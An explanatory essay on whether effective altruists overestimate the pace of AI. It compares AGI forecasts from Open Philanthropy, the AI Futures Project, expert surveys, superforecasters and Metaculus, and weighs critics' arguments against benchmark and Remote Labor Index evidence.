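# Do Effective Altruists Overestimate the Pace of AI? Their AGI Forecasts, the Criticism and the Record

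## What it means to overestimate the pace of AI

Effective altruists use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and then act on the answer. Many of them regard advanced AI as one of the world's most important problems, and some have published forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do most or all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some critics think these forecasters expect AI to advance faster than it does, while others think the movement's most influential forecasts predicted AGI decades too late.

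### Who the forecasters are

According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, staff of that charity and the careers charity 80,000 Hours coined the name "effective altruism" in 2012, when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Much of the movement's early work concerned global poverty. According to an essay with the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, members turned to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, because effort goes further on problems that others neglect. The same reasoning often leads them to causes that look obscure or exaggerated to outsiders.

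The largest funder in effective altruism is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It directs the giving of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It reports having helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, with grants for AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). AI is one of more than a dozen causes it supports. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Major-Gift Fundraising*, lists the effective altruism community among the recipients. Ajeya Cotra wrote the movement's best-known early forecast, the 2020 report Bio Anchors, while working at Open Philanthropy.

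80,000 Hours advises people on which careers do the most good, and its articles and podcasts bring AGI forecasts to a wide audience. The AI Futures Project is a small research group that produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It is better described as close to the movement than as part of it, as is the rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong and an interest in probability and errors of reasoning. Rationalists and effective altruists share many members and constantly read and argue with each other. Many people in these circles reject the label "effective altruist", and they disagree about AI, so the label describes a network with no agreed forecast.

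The date of AGI matters to this network because it changes what is worth doing. Coefficient Giving describes a "narrow window" for putting technical and policy safeguards in place. If the window is five years, a donor should spend quickly, and a student who wants to help should probably not start a long doctorate. If it is thirty years, it is worth training researchers and building institutions, and money saved now can go to better-understood projects later. People who act on a forecast that is too early waste resources on rushed work and are drawn away from other causes, while those who act on one that is too late won't build the safeguards in time.

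Someone can prepare for early AGI without thinking it likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares the problem to defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. Heavy spending on AI safety is therefore weak evidence that the spenders expect AGI soon.

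### Timelines and probabilities

People in the field call a forecast of when AGI or some other milestone will arrive a "timeline". "Overestimating timelines" could therefore mean giving dates that are too late or expecting events too soon. The charge of overestimating the pace of AI can only mean that AI advances more slowly than the forecasters expect, so their dates are too early.

Even then, a careful timeline is a spread of probability over years rather than a single date, and its parts can look very different when quoted alone. Here is an invented example from a forecaster writing at the end of 2026.

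| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in each year | Chance within the period | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 2%, 4%, 6%, then 8% | 20% | 20% |
| 2031–2035 | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| 2036–2040 | 3% | 15% | 60% |
| 2041–2060 | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| After 2060, or never | – | 20% | – |

The forecaster's single most likely year for AGI, called the mode, is 2030. The median, the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, is 2037. A newspaper could cite the mode to report that this person "predicts AGI in 2030", even though the same person sees an 80% chance that 2030 will end without AGI. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail, since AGI could arrive many decades after 2030 but at most a few years before it.

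In the story *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives about a year and a half earlier than its writers expected, as Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* Many readers took the story's dates as the forecast.

Suppose 2030 ends without AGI. The forecaster in the table gave that outcome an 80% chance, and a sceptic who had put only a 5% chance on AGI by 2030 gave it 95%. The evidence then favours the sceptic, but only by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. If AGI had arrived by 2030, the evidence would have favoured the forecaster by 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. The absence of AGI by 2030 would count heavily only against someone who had been nearly sure it would arrive. To show that a group systematically expects too much too soon, a critic needs many predictions with known outcomes, and the errors must tend in that direction.

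The table also shows why a forecast can move later even if the forecaster made no mistake. Once 2030 has passed without AGI, the forecaster must strike out the first row and spread the remaining 80% over the later years in the same proportions. Half of that 80% falls before the end of 2040, so the median moves from 2037 to 2040. The forecaster has learned only that AI did not reach AGI in four years. A larger shift would mean the forecaster had also changed their mind about something else.

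Forecasts of how capable AI will be at a fixed date work the same way. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the length of software task that the best AI system would complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours of human work, her 20th percentile as about 15 hours and her 80th as about 40. In March, she thought these figures were already much too low. Because she had published a range as well as a median, readers can tell how surprised she should have been.

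### Which AGI, and which stage

Two forecasters can also give different dates because they are forecasting different things. Sarma and colleagues list about eight definitions in use. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the meaning given above. The AI Futures Project uses a higher bar, AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bio Anchors forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need criteria that someone can check, so their questions often set a lower bar than any of these.

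The choice of milestone can matter more than every other disagreement. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of the gap probably comes from how the survey worded its questions. In the RAND review, the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the delay. But machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, and 69 years seems a long time for adoption alone.

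Capability and deployment are still different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a system with some ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when businesses use it widely, and when productivity or employment measurably changes. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Software spreads faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old lags may not hold. Even so, slow economic change alone does not show that a forecast predicted a capability too early.

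### Effective compute

Many AGI forecasts start from compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers can get more compute by buying more or better chips.

They can also use the compute they have more efficiently. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach the same performance with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer using it can do as much as a rival with twice the hardware and the old method. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency. If physical compute grows 3-fold in a year and efficiency improves 2-fold, effective compute grows 3 × 2 = 6-fold. After two such years, it is 36 times its starting level.

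If growth in physical compute slowed from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year while efficiency kept doubling annually, effective compute would still triple each year. A 36-fold gain would then take a little over three years instead of two. This assumes that the two factors are independent, but they may not be, because researchers need compute to test new methods.

### Time horizon

Effective compute measures the inputs to AI development. The most widely quoted measure of the resulting capabilities is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

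METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their successes and failures. If *t* is the time a task takes a human expert and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

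The number *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is called the "50% time horizon". As a hypothetical example, if *b* = 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 10 hours and 98% of tasks that take a person about 49 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has since sped up. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

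METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a 40-hour horizon measure the difficulty of the task, not how long an AI works alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. An employer can't necessarily hand an AI with that horizon any job shorter than 40 hours. The human testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, both of which ordinary work often lacks.

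The horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal steps on the chart may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

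The larger problem for AGI forecasts is how well the measure carries over to other work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an AI to use a computer by looking at the screen. The November update included work that calls for judgment, and METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares 80% horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures companies have published for their own internal work. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

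Extending the curve into the future also requires a guess about whether doublings will get easier. The AI Futures Project's model allows each doubling to come more easily than the last, and METR notes that changing the single parameter that controls this moves the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Cotra doubts that the concept of a time horizon makes sense for very long tasks, because people usually split a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks, and an AI that could do the pieces might not need a year-long horizon.

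### Where people disagree

Most people in the debate agree that AI has improved quickly. They disagree about whether past forecasts predicted faster or slower progress than actually occurred, and about how much success on benchmarks should count in forecasts about ordinary work. They also disagree about who makes the forecasts. People who already think AGI is near have more reason to join a movement that worries about it, take jobs in AI safety and write about timelines, so agreement within the community may partly reflect who joined. That would make the agreement weaker evidence, though it would not make the forecasts wrong.

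Wiblin argues that AI companies have expanded partly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other uses, and that by about 2032, at current rates, there will be little left to take. He regards 2028 to 2032 as the decisive period for AGI and expects slower progress afterwards if it has not arrived. A slowdown in compute growth would give forecasters a reason to push their later dates back, but less of a reason if they expect AI to automate much of AI research before the slowdown.

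## What effective altruists have forecast, and how it compares with others

### Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, wrote that transformative AI (in roughly the sense Bio Anchors later used) had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Although a 10% chance means it probably won't arrive by then, he offered the figure as a reason to fund work on AI risk early.

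In 2020, Cotra's Bio Anchors estimated how much compute it might take to train transformative AI, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and projected when a developer could afford it. Her median forecast was about 2050, and she gave roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

In 2021, Karnofsky put the odds at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Eli Lifland, who now forecasts for the AI Futures Project, held much the same view that year and quotes these odds in the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Karnofsky's figure for 2036 had barely changed since 2016, although five of the twenty years to 2036 had passed.

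Cotra made a larger revision in 2022, bringing her median forward to about 2040. She also raised her estimate of the chance by 2036 to about 35%, roughly tripling the odds.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that built on Bio Anchors. In his model, AI gradually takes over research tasks, and each one it takes over speeds up work on the rest. He defined AGI as AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as people can. His best-known result gave even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to all of them in under three years. The date of AGI depended heavily on how much compute he assumed it would need, for which he drew on Cotra's estimates. For any given compute requirement, his model reaches AGI sooner than hers because partly automated research speeds up progress before AGI arrives.

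In March 2025, 80,000 Hours published an article by its co-founder, Benjamin Todd, arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He argued that four sources of progress would continue through 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), letting models reason for longer before they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, now thinks he expected too little in that article.

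80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* collected the views of several groups in 2025. In January of that year, the heads of AI companies gave dates that implied a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, though they didn't clearly define AGI. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI, expected AGI considerably sooner than it had in 2022. The article cautions that forecasters earn their reputations by predicting current events, and that this skill may not carry over to unprecedented technology decades away.

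### The AI Futures Project

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, have published a history of their median AGI forecasts. They mostly use AGI to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. Some of the older entries are reconstructions. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 median from a single Metaculus answer, in which Kokotajlo gave machines a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040.

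| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
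| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner |

In 2021, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI were 31 years apart. By the time they published a scenario together, the gap had narrowed to three years, almost entirely because Lifland moved his forecast earlier. Kokotajlo's median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since 2021.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, described how AI might automate its own development during 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the original date because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been a nuisance, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral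 Codex Ten. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

During the rest of 2025, both forecasters moved their forecasts later. Lifland corrected errors in the group's forecasting model and took account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, while Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the story. Several newspapers then overstated the change because they compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, more than three times what the passage of nine months could account for.

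The direction reversed in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

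Part of that change came from new data and part from Kokotajlo's judgment. He shortened his estimate of how fast METR's time horizon was doubling from 5.5 months to 4, following METR's data. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the second change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

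Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to rely less on the time horizon, since nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. In August they turned to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolated the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

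months to go = 5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. The date depends a lot on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. METR had measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought those figures were too low. Answers to an internal survey of Anthropic's employees averaged 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would move the date to about May 2029.

The full model, which also allows for AI speeding up research, gave earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder became November 2027, with a 90% chance by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, though Lifland's forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that extrapolating the time horizon, uplift and company revenue all led to similar dates. The agreement is only modestly reassuring, because he chose the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026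 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

The same update clarified that, from August onwards, the dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without a government or company deliberately slowing it. If a government imposed a pause and AGI came in 2035, that would not show that these forecasts had been too early.

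On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest forecast change of the year in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They date its arrival to the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given this milestone even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

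Others close to the movement thought this went a little too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He would still be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development down.

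### Polls of the wider community

A poll on the Effective Altruism Forum offers a view beyond those of a few prominent forecasters. In late 2025, a user asked readers by what year AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2035, or about 2034 after adjusting for the fixed list of options, which jumped from 2032 to 2035. About 15% of voters expected AGI by 2030 or sooner. One commenter put the chance of AGI by 2035 at less than 1 in 10,000.

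The organiser compared this with a median of 2030 on LessWrong. The LessWrong figure came from a 2023 survey, and the gap of about two years between the two polls may explain part of the difference. The organiser also suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote, in which case effective altruists as a whole expect AGI later than 2035.

The leaders of the field gave slightly earlier dates. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, 59 attendees agreed to share their answers to a survey that defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range from 2027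 to 2045. 73% of respondents thought AGI was at least 50% likely by the end of 2035, but only 22% thought so for 2030.

The definition includes physical work, so meeting it takes capable robots as well as capable software. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. This makes the attendees' view closer to the AI Futures Project's than it looks from the dates. In January 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI, which doesn't require robots, was later than the attendees' median for AI that does.

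The narrow spread of those answers reflects only how close respondents' medians are, and each respondent may be much less certain than that spread suggests. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder, for example, has a middle 80% that runs from 2027 to 2070.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes another group with similar views in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch says they were mostly junior AI professionals with opinions fairly common in the AI safety community.

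### Researchers, superforecasters and prediction platforms

The RAND review sorts AGI forecasts by method. Forecasting platforms pool the guesses of people who compete to be accurate, compute-based models extrapolate hardware and spending, and surveys collect the opinions of people who study AI. Sarma and colleagues found that in early 2026, forecasts from platforms and compute-based models centred on the 2030s, while in the latest large survey of researchers they had, the date was 2047. Forecasts from all three methods had moved substantially earlier over five years.

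At the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, the best-known forecasting platform, gave even odds of a general AI system by about 2031. The criteria combine a long, adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, with exam questions, programming problems and the assembly of a model car. A machine could pass all of these and still be unable to do most jobs, so the date should be earlier than one for AGI. It is also doubtful that Metaculus is independent of effective altruists, because Kokotajlo and Lifland have both forecast there and it draws many people who read the same websites as effective altruists do.

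Nearly everyone relies on AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the rationalist community, for the views of AI researchers. It surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals, and asks when unaided machines will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) reports an aggregate date of 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, a shift of two years over six years of rapid progress. In October 2023, fourteen months after the 2022 survey and with ChatGPT released in between, 2,778 researchers gave an aggregate date of 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027.

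AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". The researchers answered before *AI 2027* appeared and before nearly all the progress that led Kokotajlo and Lifland to move their forecast dates in 2026, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers expect now.

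The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides a more recent comparison. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The panel uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

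People usually quote the experts' median as 2050, but this assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts put a 25% chance on AGI before 2039 and a 75% chance before 2065. An even chance without that assumption corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5% (50/80), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a conditional median of 2047.

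LEAP's members were asked when more than half of the panel would accept that AGI exists, so their forecasts depend on expert agreement as well as technology. Experts often dispute such claims for years after they are arguably true, which could make the forecast dates later. Some critics see a possible bias in the opposite direction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points to a different LEAP question, on progress by 2030, in which the slowest scenario already comes close to AGI. That could draw answers towards faster progress, but it has no direct bearing on the AGI dates.

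On average, LEAP's experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with or above agriculture among technologies, a level close to the threshold for transformative AI. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave transformative AI a 50% chance by the same year. LEAP's experts gave AGI by their own definition only about a 20% chance by 2039, so some of the apparent gap between them and effective altruists comes from the definition used.

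### The 69-year gap

The 2023 AI Impacts survey produced two dates 69 years apart, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. AI Impacts gave each participant only one version of the question, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers.

Sarma and colleagues' explanation relies partly on slow deployment, which fits the survey's wording badly. The survey counts an occupation as fully automatable once machines *could be built* to do it better and more cheaply than people, and it instructs respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Both versions of the question are therefore about capability. If anything, full automation of labour should come first, since many tasks belong to no occupation.

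A likelier explanation is that the two questions bring different things to mind. People who hear "every task" may think of the things they have watched AI learn to do. People who hear "every occupation" may think of surgeons, plumbers and nursery teachers, and look for the one that will take longest to automate. The survey encouraged this, because it first asked the second group about several particular occupations and had them name one they thought would be among the last to be automated.

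The form of the answer also affects forecasts. Researchers tend to give later dates when asked for the chance of an event within 10, 20 or 50 years than when asked for the year by which it reaches a given chance. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates two steps in the analysis, fitting a complete probability curve to the few points each person supplies and combining the curves. Either step can change the result. For example, if three researchers have medians of 2035, 2050 and 2150, the middle answer is 2050 and the average is 2078.

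Someone who had thought carefully about when AGI will arrive would not move the date by seven decades because a question was phrased differently. Most of the respondents are experts in building AI systems, which gives them little practice in forecasting, and many had probably never worked out a date before taking the survey. The 2047 figure is therefore weak evidence that effective altruists' forecasts are too early, and the 2116 figure is even weaker evidence.

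Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stays the same. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved about 12 years earlier, from 2059 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts also widened the sample from two publication venues to six, so a little of the change may come from who answered. But both dates moved earlier, which suggests that a year of visible progress persuaded many researchers that AI was advancing faster than they had thought.

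### How far apart the groups are

The table sets the main forecasts side by side.

| Date of forecast | Source | What has to exist | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 |
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI | About 2060 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2059 |
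| 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Every occupation automatable | 2116 |
| Start of 2025 | Metaculus | A system that passes a set of tests | About 2031 |
| Late 2025 | Effective Altruism Forum readers | AI that can do experts' intellectual tasks | 2034–2035 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 and 2035 |
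| February 2026 | Summit attendees | AI able to automate over 90% of jobs | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AI that beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050 if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | As above | 2047 if before 2100 |

Around 2021, the movement's main funder and AI researchers made nearly the same forecasts. Karnofsky gave even odds by 2060, between the researchers' dates of 2059 and 2061, and Cotra's date was about a decade earlier. Superforecasters were the outliers. In a 2022 tournament, they gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and about a 20% chance that he would do so by 2050.

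Since then, every group has moved its forecasts earlier, and effective altruists have moved theirs the most. By the spring of 2026, the Summit's attendees expected AGI about 17 years earlier than LEAP's experts did on the usual figures, and more than 20 years earlier when the experts' doubts that it will arrive this century are counted. Effective altruists' forecasts differ most from those of expert panels and superforecasters, and are nearly the same as Metaculus's. The heads of AI companies expected AGI sooner than most effective altruists did.

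The disagreement is mostly about the 2030s. Nearly three-quarters of Summit respondents gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, while LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance by 2039. Few people on either side have ruled out later dates. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 60% chance by 2065, and in his August forecast Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would not arrive by 2070.

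Since November, a second disagreement has emerged within the community, over how likely AGI is by the end of 2027. In February, the earliest year that any of the 59 attendees gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2027. Some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think TED-AI is more likely than not to arrive by the end of that year.

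## The case that effective altruists expect AI to advance too fast

Critics of the early AGI dates argue that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, that AI has yet to master the hardest human skills, that forecasters keep postponing AGI, that too many things must go right for it to arrive so soon, and that organisations change slowly. Most of these critics wrote in 2023 or 2025, so there is now some evidence to check their arguments against.

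### Benchmark scores and real work

James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, has been criticising AGI forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2018. In May 2025 he replied to an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. They had argued that AI's total "cognitive labour" was growing about 25-fold a year, while the world's research effort grew by less than 5%. They expected science and technology to speed up enormously once AI's contribution rivalled that of human researchers.

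Fodor thought the comparison was lopsided because it included AI's gains from better hardware and methods but left out the better tools that human researchers get every year. He also doubted that the 25-fold growth would last, because its components depend on each other. If methods stop improving, investors will stop paying for larger data centres. Many technologies improve very quickly at first and then slow down, as genome sequencing did when its cost stopped falling so quickly. He saw early signs of a slowdown in GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, which had disappointed users that spring.

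His other complaint was that MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on benchmarks. Psychologists check that an intelligence test predicts performance on other tasks before they trust it, but AI researchers seldom do the same for benchmarks. Models often fail when someone rewords a problem or makes it harder, and sometimes their training data already contained the answers. On one new set of mathematics problems, the best model scored 25% and the others scored below 5%.

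One of the essay's authors conceded much of this in reply, including that benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to real work and that AGI by 2030 looked less likely than it had six months before. But he pointed out that progress often consists of overlapping S-curves, with a new method taking over as an old one levels off, so progress can continue after a method is exhausted.

That reply has held up well. Fodor knew of no case in which a language model had significantly sped up any part of science. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) opens with a list of recent achievements that includes formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Leaked answers can't explain these results, because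 nobody had the answers beforehand.

His point about benchmarks and real work needs a different test, and the best available is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including 3D animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent gets the brief and the client's files and has to produce the finished work. Trained evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

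In October 2025, when models were already doing very well on exams, the best agent managed this on only 2.5% of projects, which strongly supported Fodor's argument. The scores since then come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index's July update, and from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed to a client's standard |
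|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Between October 2025 and July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the rise. In July the evaluators added a second AI that acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for other models. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, though it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. In November the runners-up, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, half the leader's score.

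Even so, a sixteen-fold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was learning little more than how to pass tests. Fodor was right in 2025 that high scores did not translate into ordinary work, and scores still overstate how well AI can do that work, since the best agent fails on most of these projects. But the gap has been closing fast, and a forecaster who treated it as permanent would have underestimated AI's progress.

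### Perception, long tasks and remote work

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, thought it would take about 20 years to automate all remote work, meaning jobs people can do from home on a computer. He gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He acknowledged that this forecast was aggressive by the general public's standards, but it was much later than the forecasts of most people who work on AI.

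He first estimated how much the AI industry would earn if it did all of this work. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. He extended this to the rest of the world, where such jobs are less common, and got roughly $20 trillion. In 2024, customers spent about $100 billion on chips from Nvidia, the main supplier to AI companies. If that spending doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years.

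Erdil expected growth to slow well before then, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took about 1.43 times as long as the one before, seven doublings would take about 26 years. His precedent was the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year during the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

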